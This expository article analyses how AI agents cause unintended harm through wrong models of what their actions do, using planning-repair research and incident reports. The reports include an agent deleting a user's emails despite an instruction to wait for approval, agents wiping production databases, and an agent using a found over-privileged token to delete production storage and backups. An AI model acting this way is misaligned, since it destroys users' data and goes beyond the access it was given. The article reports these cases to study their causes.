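# Errors in an Agent's Model of Its Actions as a Source of Unintended Behavior

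## What an agent believes about its actions and what it wants

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result, such as a program that plans routes for a warehouse robot or a language model that types commands into a company's servers. When an agent does something its designers and users did not intend, it may want the right thing but be wrong about what its actions do, although people often suspect its goals. Customers lose the same data whether a program deletes their database because it thinks the delete command affects only a test copy or because its designers reward it for freeing disk space.

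The repairs differ, though, because better documentation would help a program that misunderstands the command but not one that understands it and wants the space. This problem arises in classical planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions using a written description of what each action does. It also arises in agents that run on large language models, which carry over assumptions about tools and commands from training, and in reinforcement learning, where a numerical reward stands in for what the designers want.

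### How an agent chooses

Decision theory offers a simple picture of an agent. It predicts what would follow from each action open to it, and picks the action whose predicted result it ranks highest. Where it is uncertain, it weighs each possible result by its probability:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{s} b(s) \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s, a)\, U(s')$$

- $A$ is the set of actions that the agent thinks it may do, and $a$ is any one of them.
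- $s$ is a situation the agent might be in now, and $b(s)$ is the probability it gives to being in that situation.
- $\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability, by the agent's lights, that doing $a$ in situation $s$ leads to a new situation $s'$. This is the agent's action model. The hat marks it as an estimate; $T$ without a hat stands for what the action really does.
- $U(s')$ is the utility of the new situation, a number for how much the agent wants it.
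- $\arg\max$ picks out the action with the highest total, and $a^*$ is that action.

An action model covers an action's preconditions, which must hold before the agent can do it (a door must be unlocked before it can be opened), and its effects, which are what the action makes true or false. The agent chooses using its model $\hat{T}$ and its belief $b$ about the current situation, but the outcome depends on the true dynamics $T$ and the actual situation. Few real agents compute the expected-utility sum, and nobody can read a table of utilities off a language model. The formula is useful here mainly because each kind of error corresponds to a different term in it.

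Suppose a house-sitter washes the owner's wool jumper at 60 degrees and it shrinks two sizes. She may have known it was wool but thought hot water wouldn't harm it. This is an action-model error, a fault in $\hat{T}$. She may have known that hot water shrinks wool but thought the jumper was cotton. This is a state error, a false belief about the present situation, in $b$. She may have known it would shrink but thought the owner, who makes felt from old knitwear, had left it out for that purpose. This is an authorization error, a false belief about what she may do or what the owner wants her to do, and it puts an action into $A$ that does not belong there. Or she may have known that it would shrink and that the owner would object, but wanted it to fit her daughter. This is a goal error, in which her $U$ differs from the owner's.

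Authorization is the hardest of these to classify because agents can treat it in different ways. Some agents treat permission as a hard limit on $A$. Others put weight in $U$ on doing what the user asked, so for them a false belief about the request is another false belief about the situation. An agent that knowingly crosses the limit has no authorization error, because its belief about the permission is correct. The problem is in its goals, which give the permission too little weight.

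*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts an incident in which an agent called OpenClaw purged the emails of a safety director at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent had summarized its conversation history along the way, and the summary dropped that instruction. The cause seems to have been an error about authorization, since nothing in the account suggests that the agent misunderstood what deletion does.

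### A correct command in the wrong place

Action-model errors and state errors look distinct in the laundry room. On a server they are much harder to tell apart.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open-weight language models chores in the databases of an invented shop. Each database held production data (the live records) and staging data (a copy for testing), and the chores included requests such as "Staging looks corrupted. Reset it completely." On Valkey, a database that stores values under keys, 57 trials ended in the permanent loss of protected data. In 23 of those trials, the model issued FLUSHDB, a command that empties whichever database the session currently points to. The model meant to empty staging but emptied production, because production was in database 0, where every connection starts.

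An agent that flushes the wrong database could be making either of two errors, and the logged command and the loss would be the same in both cases. It might know exactly what FLUSHDB does but wrongly believe that its session points to staging. Its action model is then correct, and the error is about the state. Or it might have no view about sessions and suppose that a flush issued during a staging task will reach staging. In that case, it is wrong about the command.

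The agent's choice depends on $b$ and $\hat{T}$ only through $\sum_s b(s)\,\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a)$, its overall prediction for action $a$, and many pairs of beliefs yield the same prediction. For example, one agent may believe that a command empties the current database and that the current database is staging. Another may believe that the command empties staging whichever database is current. Both predict an empty staging database, but if they are wrong, they need different remedies. The first agent, if it has a state error, needs to ask the server which database it is connected to. The second has an action-model error and needs to read the manual, because it could learn which database it is on without seeing why that matters.

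Another 15 of the 57 trials involved FLUSHALL, which empties every database on the server. A false belief about the current connection cannot explain these trials, because FLUSHALL has the same effect from any connection. The model may have misjudged what the command would delete, believed that the server held only staging data, or given production data no weight. Kaya and colleagues rightly warn that their choice of layout affects the Valkey figures. A state error does damage only when the actual state makes the action harmful, and if production had been in any database other than 0, a stray FLUSHDB on a fresh connection would have left it intact.

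The same confusion caused a real company to lose its data for a day. Kaya and colleagues report that in February 2026 a coding agent was moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a "state file" of what exists. The agent ran the destroy command, which worked as designed, but the state file was out of date and so was wrong about what there was to destroy. The command deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. The company recovered the data only because Amazon's support staff had another snapshot internally.

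### Petrol and tonic

Philosophers studied this structure long before language models were used as agents. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol is gin. Williams asked whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it.

Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. But he also noted that if the man does drink it, we can explain why by citing what he wanted and what he believed, and the explanation has the same form whether the belief is true or false. Williams concluded that the man has no reason to drink the petrol but acts rationally, relative to his false belief, in drinking it, which in the formula means that he maximizes correctly with an inaccurate $b$.

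Suppose a second man at the same table knows that the bottle holds petrol and wants petrol. He pours the same measure, adds the same tonic and drinks, just like the first man, who wants gin and thinks the bottle holds gin. Both men act in line with their beliefs and desires. If they swapped desires but kept their beliefs, neither would drink, because each would think the bottle held something he didn't want. An onlooker who sees either man drink can tell that he wants what he thinks is in the bottle, but not whether that is gin or petrol.

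Williams added that we can describe the first drinker as wanting gin or as wanting to drink what is in this bottle. His desire for gin is harmless, and he is wrong to think that this bottle will satisfy it. He wants to drink what is in the bottle only because of that false belief, and would stop wanting to if he lost the belief. An observer who knows what the bottle holds and notes that the man "wants the contents of that bottle" will therefore record a desire for petrol. The note is accurate in a way, but it makes a state error look like a goal error. Much of what an agent wants in the middle of a task is like this, because it consists of things the agent wants only because it believes they will serve some further end.

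### The shopping list

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. If the detective's list says butter but the basket holds margarine, the mistake is in his record, and he should correct it. If the shopper's list says butter, the mistake is in his performance, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. Frost's *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (2012) quotes this passage and builds on it.

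An agent's $b$ and $\hat{T}$ are like a detective's lists, which should change when they don't match the world. Its $U$ is like a shopping list. Anscombe noted that a shopping list plays the same role whether the shopper wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him as an order. We can illustrate the goal error by changing her example slightly. Suppose the wife wants butter, but the husband carries his own list with margarine on it. He can buy exactly what is on his list, with no false beliefs about the shops or the packets, and still bring home the wrong thing.

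Her example also shows a kind of error that the formula leaves out, a mistake in performance that doesn't rest on a false belief. As Frost points out, the shopper may have made his mistake because he took the margarine for butter. But he could also have made it without any false belief. In Anscombe's other case, a person says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. That person may know which button is which and have chosen the right one, but pressed the other. Software agents plausibly make mistakes of this kind too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* lists a case in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol expanded the shorthand for a home directory incorrectly and then deleted the user's whole home directory. The agent could have held a false belief about what the shorthand stood for, or it could equally have known and written the wrong thing.

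Anscombe describes another shopper, who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. She would not say that he makes a mistake in performance, because he never makes a purchase that he could get wrong. In automated planning, this is a failed precondition. He is right about how to buy things, but buying the tackle requires a shop that sells it.

### Not knowing, and not checking

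*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from very capable systems, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. A system is misaligned when it "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". It makes a mistake when a short run of its outputs directly causes harm and it did not know that they would lead to consequences the developer did not intend. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it. This agent makes a state error. If it knew the condition of the line but misjudged what a given load would do to it, it would be making an action-model error, which would also count as a mistake under the paper's definition.

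Whether a harm counts as a mistake or as misalignment affects which safeguards apply. Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes from their plan because, they argue, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, should handle harms where there is no adversary. Most of the specialized methods address misalignment.

This definition depends on the word "knowingly", which they interpret broadly. On their fuller definition, behavior is misaligned if the system causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is any factor that the system could in principle predict, even if it cannot put the factor into words and researchers would have to train a probe on its internal activations to find it. Flawed beliefs can count as intrinsic reasons. In one of their scenarios, training rewards a stock-trading system for profits and penalizes it when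 it gets caught at insider trading, and the resulting system "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate. They still class its behavior as misaligned, because training selected the false belief for the reward it brought. By contrast, an assistant that jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral has made a mistake, because the harm depended on a fact outside the system that nobody had told it.

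These definitions do not clearly classify an agent that failed to check something it could have known, a failure lawyers would call negligence. When the model flushes production, the fact that its session points to production is external to it, as the funeral was, and no probe would find that fact in the activations. But the model could have learned it with a single query. Its habit of acting without looking is internal, and training may well have produced that habit by rewarding quick completion. The same event therefore looks like a mistake because the model lacked a fact, and like misalignment because it did not check. Shah and colleagues do say that their areas overlap and are not meant as a strict categorization.

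A little arithmetic shows why not checking is so hard to classify. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to being on the production database, $L$ the loss it expects from a flush there, $g$ the gain from flushing staging, and $c$ the cost of looking first. Flushing at once is worth $(1-p)g - pL$. Looking first, and stopping if it turns out to be production, is worth $(1-p)g - c$. So the agent should look whenever

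$$pL > c.$$

With $p = 0.02$, $L = 1000$ and $c = 1$, the agent should run the query, because the expected loss from not looking is $pL = 20$, well above $c$. An agent that puts $p$ at 0.0005 will skip the query because it is overconfident about the situation. An agent that agrees on 0.02 but puts $L$ at 40 will skip it too. It may think that a backup will undo the flush, which is a false belief about what its actions do, or it may care too little about the customers' data, which is a goal error. An agent that has learned to put too much weight on avoiding extra steps has an inflated $c$ and also skips the query.

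Williams left some room to say that such an agent had a reason to look. He held that someone can have a reason without knowing it because they don't know a fact that would motivate them if they did, as long as that fact bears closely and immediately on what they are doing. The contents of a bottle someone is about to drink from surely meet this condition, and so does the name of a database an agent is about to empty.

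### Three views of where the fault lies

An agent may do harm because it wants the right result but has a false model of which actions will achieve it. If so, correcting the model should stop the behavior.

Much of the AI safety literature attributes unintended behavior to an agent's goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares definitions, including one from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who reserves "misaligned behavior" for unintended behavior that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. By that definition, the man who mistakes petrol for gin is not misaligned. On this view, an accurate action model is not reassuring, because it makes an agent with a bad goal better at achieving that goal.

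In the remaining view, the false belief belongs to the person who built or deployed the agent. The agent may know what its actions do and pursue exactly what it was told to, while the designer is wrong about what those actions are or where they lead. Kaya and colleagues describe an agent at the company PocketOS that ran into a credential mismatch in April 2026 while working on a staging task. It found an access token in an unrelated file, with far broader permissions than the token should have had, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. Whatever the agent believed about that volume, the people who gave it the staging task presumably did not think it could delete production.

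## Classical planning: a correct planner with a wrong model of its actions

In classical planning, unintended behavior has few possible causes other than an error in the action model. A planning program, or planner, works from two pieces of text. The domain model lists the actions and what each one does. The task lists the facts that hold at the start and the goal, meaning the facts that should hold at the end. Since the goal is written down, nobody has to guess what goal the planner is pursuing.

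Designers can prove a classical planner sound, which means that every plan it returns will reach the goal if the domain model and the stated initial state are correct. Anyone can also check a plan by replaying it step by step against the domain model, which is quick even when finding the plan was slow. So if a sound planner's plan goes wrong in the world, the fault must lie in the domain model, the stated initial state or the stated goal. Failures during execution count as faults in the domain model, because classical domain models assume that an action always has its listed effects and that nothing else changes the world. The model is therefore false if a robot's gripper slips or a passer-by interferes.

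### A tray and a pair of gloves

Most domain models use a scheme that descends from STRIPS, a planning system that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. A state $s$ is the set of facts that are true at some moment. An action $a$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$, and STRIPS splits its effects into add effects $\text{add}(a)$, the facts it makes true, and delete effects $\text{del}(a)$, the facts it makes false. If every precondition is in $s$, doing $a$ produces the state

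$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

Applying an action removes the deleted facts from the state and then inserts the added ones. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998, is the standard way to describe actions to a planner.

Consider a hospital robot that dresses wounds. It starts with clean gloves on, and its goal is *wound-dressed*. Its modeler has described three actions:

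| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch-tray | none | have-tray | nothing |
| change-gloves | none | gloves-clean | nothing |
| dress-wound | gloves-clean, have-tray | wound-dressed | nothing |

The trays are in a store room, and the robot has to turn the door handle to get in, which dirties its gloves. The modeler forgot this, so fetch-tray lacks a delete effect. In PDDL the faulty entry looks like this, and the repair would be to add `(not (gloves-clean))` to its last line:

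```
(:action fetch-tray
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and)
  :effect (and (have-tray)))
```

The shortest plan is to fetch the tray and then dress the wound. In the model, fetching the tray changes the state from {gloves-clean} to {gloves-clean, have-tray}. This satisfies both preconditions of dress-wound, so the plan is valid. When the robot carries out the plan on the ward, it returns with the tray and dirty gloves, then dresses the wound. Dirty gloves don't physically prevent this, because the clean-gloves precondition is only a hygiene rule. If the model had included the missing delete effect, the same planner would have had the robot change its gloves before dressing the wound.

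The goal doesn't mention infection, but if the modeler adds "the wound is not infected" to it, the planner returns the same two steps, because no action in this domain causes infections. Adding one delete effect prevents the harm without changing the goal, which is strong evidence that the action model is at fault. Action errors and goal errors can still be hard to separate, because *gloves-clean*, a precondition of dress-wound, is something the hospital wants. If the modeler had left it out, the omission could count as an error about the action or a gap in the goal.

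### Why the list of effects is never complete

The modeler's mistake comes from three old problems in describing actions. The frame problem is how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged (fetching a tray doesn't discharge the patient) without writing an endless list. STRIPS handles this by assuming that facts change only as a result of action effects, which *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) states as an axiom. This assumption saves a great deal of writing, but it turns every omitted effect into a false claim, so the faulty entry implies that the gloves stay clean. The qualification problem is that an action's preconditions can't all be listed either, since the store room could be locked or empty, or the robot's battery could be flat. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. For example, the handle dirties the glove, the glove dirties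 the edge of the tray, and the tray dirties whatever the robot sets it down on. Nobody could write all of this down, so every domain model of a real place leaves things out.

### Why search favors errors

A planner looks for the plan that seems best under its model, and that tends to be a plan the model overestimates. An incomplete model may therefore not be good enough, even if its errors are small and it overestimates plans as often as it underestimates them.

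Suppose ten plans are each worth 0, and the planner's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, so the planner picks a plan that looks worth about 1.54 on average and gets 0. With a hundred such plans, the highest estimate averages about 2.51. Searching more plans therefore increases the overestimate for the chosen plan, but tests of the model on randomly drawn plans will show no bias.

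The usual correction is to shrink estimates toward the average. If the plans' true values vary as widely as the errors do, the best guess at a plan's value is halfway between its estimate and the average. Shrinking corrects the planner's estimates, but it changes which plan the planner picks only if some estimates are less reliable than others. It also requires knowing how large the errors are, which the author of a hand-written domain rarely knows.

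In classical planning a plan either works or doesn't, and the same bias shows up as false shortcuts. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis et al., 2026) proves that adding a precondition, adding a delete effect or removing an add effect can never give a task new solutions. Conversely, forgetting a precondition or a delete effect can add plans that look valid but can never remove any. Some of the extra plans skip a step, and a planner that prefers short plans will choose those. On the ward, the harmful plan has two steps and the safe one has three, so the planner is certain to pick the harmful one. If the modeler had instead added an unnecessary precondition, the planner would have returned a longer plan or none, and someone would have asked why the robot wasn't moving.

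### Planning around known gaps

Sometimes a modeler knows where her knowledge runs out. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let her mark a precondition or effect as merely possible and say how likely it is to be real. If she marks $K$ of them, there are $2^K$ ways to settle her doubts, and each yields a complete domain model, called a completion. The robustness of a plan $\pi$ is the total probability of the completions $D_i$ in which it reaches the goal:

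$$R(\pi) = \sum_{i \,:\, \pi \text{ succeeds in } D_i} \Pr(D_i)$$

A mark without a stated probability is treated as having probability ½. If no mark has a stated probability, robustness is the share of completions in which the plan works.

Suppose the modeler suspects that fetching the tray may dirty the gloves. She also suspects that hospital rules may require a nurse in the room for dress-wound, and no action in her domain summons a nurse. These two doubts give four completions:

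| Fetching dirties the gloves | Dressing needs a nurse | Fetch, dress | Fetch, change gloves, dress |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | works | works |
| yes | no | fails | works |
| no | yes | fails | fails |
| yes | yes | fails | fails |

The short plan works in 1 of 4 completions. Changing the gloves restores the fact that fetching may have deleted, so the plan with this extra step works in 2 of 4. No plan can do better, because no action supplies the nurse. If the modeler thinks fetching is 90% likely to dirty the gloves and the nurse rule is 20% likely to hold, the short plan's robustness is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ and the longer plan's is 0.8.

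This kind of uncertainty differs from chance because retrying doesn't help. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a robot's gripper may be unable to lift heavy balls. If it fails once it will fail every time, so a robust plan needs a backup that doesn't share the defect. In one of their experiments, a planner had to move heavy containers between two cities with robots from up to five manufacturers. There was a 0.7 chance that a given manufacturer's robots couldn't load the containers, so a plan using robots from $k$ manufacturers succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^k$. With five manufacturers available, the planner found a 48-step plan for a required robustness of 0.3 and a 66-step plan for 0.4. Two manufacturers would have given 0.51, but the longer plan used all five because the method ignores action costs.

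Two assumptions limit what robustness can guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues assume that an action leaves the state unchanged when its preconditions fail, because otherwise a backup step could never rescue a plan. This is reasonable for a gripper that fails to lift a ball, but not for a robot that bandages a wound with dirty gloves. They also assume that the true domain is one of the completions. The modeler who forgot about the door handle would not have marked it as uncertain, so the harmful plan would have a robustness of 1 under her model.

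### Tests and smallest repairs

Errors that nobody suspects have to show up some other way. Programmers find theirs by running test cases, and Lin, Grastien and Bercher, in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (2023), do the same for domain models. Their test is a positive plan, one that the modeler knows to work in reality. If the domain rejects it, a program looks for the smallest set of changes to preconditions and effects that would make it valid:

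1. Apply the current set of changes (none, to begin with) and replay the plan. If it reaches the goal, stop.
2. Otherwise, find the first step with an unmet precondition and list every single change that could help. The program could drop the precondition, make an earlier step supply the missing fact, or stop an earlier step from deleting it. Any successful repair must include at least one change from this list.
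3. Find the smallest set of changes that includes at least one from every list so far, and go back to the first step.

Finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but the program repaired all but one of the benchmark domains within a second.

The smallest repair may not be the right one. In the paper's worked example, a four-step plan has three unmet preconditions. Dropping all three would make the plan work, but so would two changes to the first action, making it add one missing fact and no longer delete another. Keeping the deletion and dropping the precondition it violates would take the same number of changes. The test can't distinguish between these two repairs, so a person has to choose one.

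Positive plans, which work in reality, would never expose the fault on the ward, because the faulty domain is too permissive and accepts all of them. In *Told You That Will Not Work*, Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025) therefore add negative plans, which the domain accepts but which fail in reality. The modeler also has to say which step fails.

Suppose she reports that "fetch, dress" fails at its second step. Any of five single changes to the domain would block that step:

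- fetching dirties the gloves;
- fetching doesn't yield a tray;
- dressing requires that the robot have no tray;
- dressing requires that the gloves not be clean;
- dressing requires that the wound already be dressed.

Only the first makes sense, but all five are equally small. If she adds the positive plan "fetch, change gloves, dress", the other four are ruled out because each would block this plan too, so one plan that should fail and one that should work are enough to identify the error.

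Lin, Grastien and colleagues tested this by adding errors to 15 standard domains. In each, they made a fifth of the actions too permissive and a fifth too strict, with some overlap. Adding negative plans raised recall, the share of errors that the program fixed, in 14 of the 15 domains. Precision, the share of proposed changes that were correct, rose in five domains and fell in seven, which they attribute to randomness in how the solver picks among equally small repairs. They also added faults typical of robotics to three domains by hand. The new method fixed every fault in all three. The older method found nothing to repair in two of them, where every fault was permissive.

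Requiring the failing step to be identified is reasonable in a simulator, where the motion software reports that the arm can't reach. The step is harder to identify on a hospital ward, where an infection appears two days later and could have many causes. The person labeling the plans may also have a model of the robot's actions that differs from the one in the file but is no more accurate. Sheng and Bercher point out in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* (2026) that a finite set of test plans can't express a property of infinitely many plans. They propose stating requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time. A hospital could then require the robot, in any plan, to change its gloves between touching a door handle and touching a wound.

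### Repair by language model

The repair program treats *gloves-clean* and *have-tray* as arbitrary strings, but a person or a language model can guess from them most of what the actions ought to do.

*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested 14 open-weight language models and OpenAI's older GPT-4o on 12 of the damaged domains. One prompt contained only the faulty domain, so the model had to work out the intended actions from their names. The other also included the positive and negative test plans. Each repair received an F1 score, which combines precision and recall to measure how closely the proposed changes match the correct ones, and a pass rate, which is the share of test plans that behave as they should after the repair.

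| Method | Sees the test plans | F1 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' repair program (2025) | yes | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.2, high reasoning effort | no | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning effort | yes | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The repair program passes every test by construction, but it often makes the wrong changes. The language models make far better changes but still fail some tests, because a single missed error can invalidate every plan that uses the affected action. On Thoughtful, a domain based on solitaire whose positive plans average 135 steps, both language models in the table scored 0.06, or about one test in 17.

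Seeing the test plans didn't improve the best F1 score. At default effort, GLM 5.2 scored 0.85 without them and 0.78 with them. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suspect that reasoning over many long plans overloads the models. Models are improving quickly. With default effort and no test plans, the best model released in 2025 scored 0.53 and the best from 2026 scored 0.85.

Some of that may be memorization, because the original domains are public and a model could reproduce the correct version. The researchers also left out a domain whose names are deliberately misleading, so the experiment favors sensible names. They recommend having a language model rank the candidate repairs and a symbolic program make sure that every test passes. This seems right for the ward, because a language model would immediately flag dirty gloves as a wrong requirement for dressing a wound.

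### Making a bad outcome unreachable

A modeler may have no test plans but know what must never happen. For this case, Pozanco and colleagues at J.P. Morgan give the planner the forbidden outcome as its goal. If the planner finds a plan, the system has a flaw, and a program then looks for the fewest changes to the actions that would make the outcome unreachable.

Their example is an approval workflow in which no application should be both approved and escalated for review. The planner finds a plan that does both. It submits the application, escalates it because of concerns about the client, then approves it directly. Requiring a "safe client" for direct approval would rule out this plan, as would removing the *escalated* mark from the escalation step.

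They compared several methods on 90 tasks. The fastest picks one fact in the forbidden outcome that few actions produce, and deletes it from the effects of those actions. It succeeded on all 90, but on the artificial tasks it made 47.8% more changes than necessary on average. Another method collects up to 100 plans that reach the forbidden outcome and computes the fewest changes that block them all. It succeeded on 49, mostly because listing the plans and solving the resulting optimization problem take a lot of computation. A breadth-first search that guarantees the smallest repair solved 42.

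Some of the repairs were absurd. In a domain about stacking blocks, one repair disabled an action by requiring block D to be on top of itself. In a satellite domain, another allowed the satellite to calibrate an instrument only if the instrument was already calibrated. Both repairs make the bad outcome unreachable in the model, which satisfies the tests but would not satisfy the modeler.

Whether such a repair improves safety depends on what the file controls. In an approval workflow, software enforces the rules in the file, so changing the file changes what can happen. A hospital can also add preconditions freely, since these only restrict what its own robot does. But deleting a real effect from a description of the physical world makes the description false. If the file listed infection as an effect of using dirty gloves, the fastest method could make infection unreachable in the model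 by deleting that line, but patients would still get infected.

The check also relies on the same action model that may be wrong. If the hospital asks the planner for a way to dress a wound with dirty gloves, the planner will find none, because the faulty domain requires clean gloves for dressing and has no action that dirties them. The hospital would then conclude that its robot is safe.

### Watching the plan run

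The robot could catch the error itself by looking at its gloves. In execution monitoring, a program compares the state that the domain model predicts after each step with the state it observes. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. The robot carries on if the two states match. A mismatch is an anomaly, and the program then checks whether the remaining steps would still work from the observed state. If they wouldn't, it repairs the rest of the plan.

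On the ward, the file predicts {gloves-clean, have-tray} after the first step, but the robot observes only {have-tray}. Dressing the wound now has an unmet precondition, so the program inserts change-gloves and the patient is not harmed. This works because the check comes before the harmful step and the robot can tell whether its gloves are clean.

All three algorithms in the comparison repair the plan but leave the domain model unchanged. Rewrite edits the last action's effects to match what happened while it computes a new plan, but the plan it returns uses the original actions. The next time the robot fetches a tray, it will therefore wrongly predict clean gloves again.

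The robot also can't identify the cause of an anomaly from a single occurrence. The gloves may be dirty because fetching dirties them, because they were dirty from the start and the initial state was wrong, or because a visitor dirtied them. Repeated checks help distinguish these causes. If the robot finds its gloves clean before every trip and dirty afterward, the action model is probably wrong.

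### Permitting only what experience has shown

A hospital that must avoid even one infection might prefer a robot that uses an action only where past experience shows what it does. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, show how to use records of successful plans, such as logs of a nurse operating the robot by remote control, to learn a domain model with this restriction. They call a learned model safe if, in every state where it permits an action, the action is possible and has exactly the predicted result.

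The method is deliberately pessimistic about preconditions. It starts by assuming that an action requires everything and changes nothing. Each record gives the complete state $s$ before the action and the complete state $s'$ after it, including which facts were false. The learner strikes out any supposed precondition that didn't hold in $s$, and adds an effect for anything that changed:

$$\text{pre}_{\text{learned}}(a) = \bigcap_{\langle s,a,s'\rangle} s \qquad\qquad \text{eff}_{\text{learned}}(a) = \bigcup_{\langle s,a,s'\rangle} (s' \setminus s)$$

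So the learned preconditions are whatever was true every time, and the learned effects are whatever the learner has seen change.

If the nurse fetched a tray even once with clean gloves on, the logs include the gloves getting dirty, and the learner records the effect that the modeler forgot. If the gloves were already dirty on every trip, the logs contain no such change, so the learned version of fetch-tray has no effect on gloves, just like the version in the faulty file. But because the gloves were dirty each time, the learner also lists dirty gloves as a precondition. A robot that starts with clean gloves then can't use fetch-tray, and the planner returns no plan instead of a harmful one. The safety proof generalizes this. If an action can change a fact but never does so in the logs, the fact already had its final value every time, and the learner makes that value a precondition.

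The price is that the planner sometimes finds no plan when one exists. Stern and Juba bound how often this happens. Suppose there are $|A|$ actions and $|\mathcal{X}|$ variables with at most $d$ values each, and that new problems resemble the old ones. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the planner fails on no more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of new problems if the number of recorded plans $m$ satisfies

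$$m \ge \frac{(2 \ln d)\,|A|}{\epsilon}\left(|\mathcal{X}| + \log_2 \frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right).$$

The hospital robot has three actions and three true-or-false facts, so the formula requires 413 recorded plans for a 10% failure rate and 95% confidence. That number is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer plans can be enough in practice. Juba and colleagues extended the method to learn general rules ("moving any truck") instead of a separate rule for every truck and place, and recovered the true model of each of 12 benchmark domains from at most two recorded plans.

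The guarantee assumes that the learner sees every fact, and that an action's effects are certain and don't depend on circumstances. Newer work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) extends safe learning to domains with quantities such as fuel, if the arithmetic is exact. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) covers effects that depend on circumstances or apply to objects the action doesn't name, but the agent learns them by experimenting, which Stern and Juba rule out because an experiment can fail. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) learns from images in which something may be out of view. If the gripper is hidden, for example, the image doesn't show whether the robot picked up the block.

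### An effect with no word for it

Every method above fails if the modeler never thought about hygiene and left the fact *gloves-clean* out of her file. In the model, changing gloves then has no effects, and dressing a wound requires only a tray.

The file has no fact for dirty gloves, so she can't mark them as a possible effect or forbid dressing a wound with them. Execution monitoring compares the predicted tray with the observed tray and finds no anomaly.

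Errors in safe learning are harder to notice. Suppose that in every log the nurse fetched a tray, changed the gloves and then dressed the wound. The learner finds that dressing requires a tray and an undressed wound. Both conditions hold once the robot has fetched the tray, so the learner permits "fetch, dress" as safe. The theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the available facts are enough to describe how the world works, and here they don't include whether the gloves have been changed.

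Repair from tests is arguably the worst, because it appears to succeed. The modeler reports that "fetch, dress" fails at its second step and that "fetch, change gloves, dress" works. The methods of Lin and colleagues and of Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher can use only facts that are already in the domain. Both tests pass if fetch-tray no longer yields a tray and change-gloves does, and no smaller repair exists. In the repaired domain, changing gloves yields a tray, so the planner's next plan will be to change gloves and dress the wound without fetching a tray.

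If the domain file has no word for a fact, the word has to come from outside the file. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote whole domain models from short descriptions of the actions. It started with an empty list of facts and invented new ones as it needed them, explaining each in English. It described 41 actions this way, and after its errors were corrected, ordinary planners used the results to solve 48 tasks. A model trained on text about hospitals may well add *gloves-clean* without being prompted to.

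But it can also leave out an effect. Guan and colleagues used an automatic validator to catch syntax errors and relied mainly on people to catch factual errors, such as missing effects. People could do this because GPT-4 had described the actions in a list they could read and correct. An agent that acts directly from a language model doesn't provide such a list.

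## Language-model agents: wrong assumptions about what tools do

An agent built on a language model also has an action model, but nobody wrote it down. When the agent runs a command that empties a folder, it relies on some expectation of what the command needs and what it will change. Its developers can infer that expectation only from what the agent does and writes.

An agent's expectation of a tool may not match the tool semantics, meaning what a tool, command or programming interface does when called, including its side effects and scope. This mismatch is an action-model error, like the missing line about dirty gloves.

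### Where the expectations come from

Most of an agent's wrong assumptions about tools come from its model's training text. The model learned about common commands from manuals, tutorials and forum answers, which cover many systems and versions and are sometimes wrong. On Linux, the `mv` command fails with an error when someone tries to move several files into a folder that doesn't exist, as a programmer demonstrated in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. In the same discussion, people gave three different accounts of what the Windows `move` command does in that case, and a model trained on forum posts has learned from disagreements like this.

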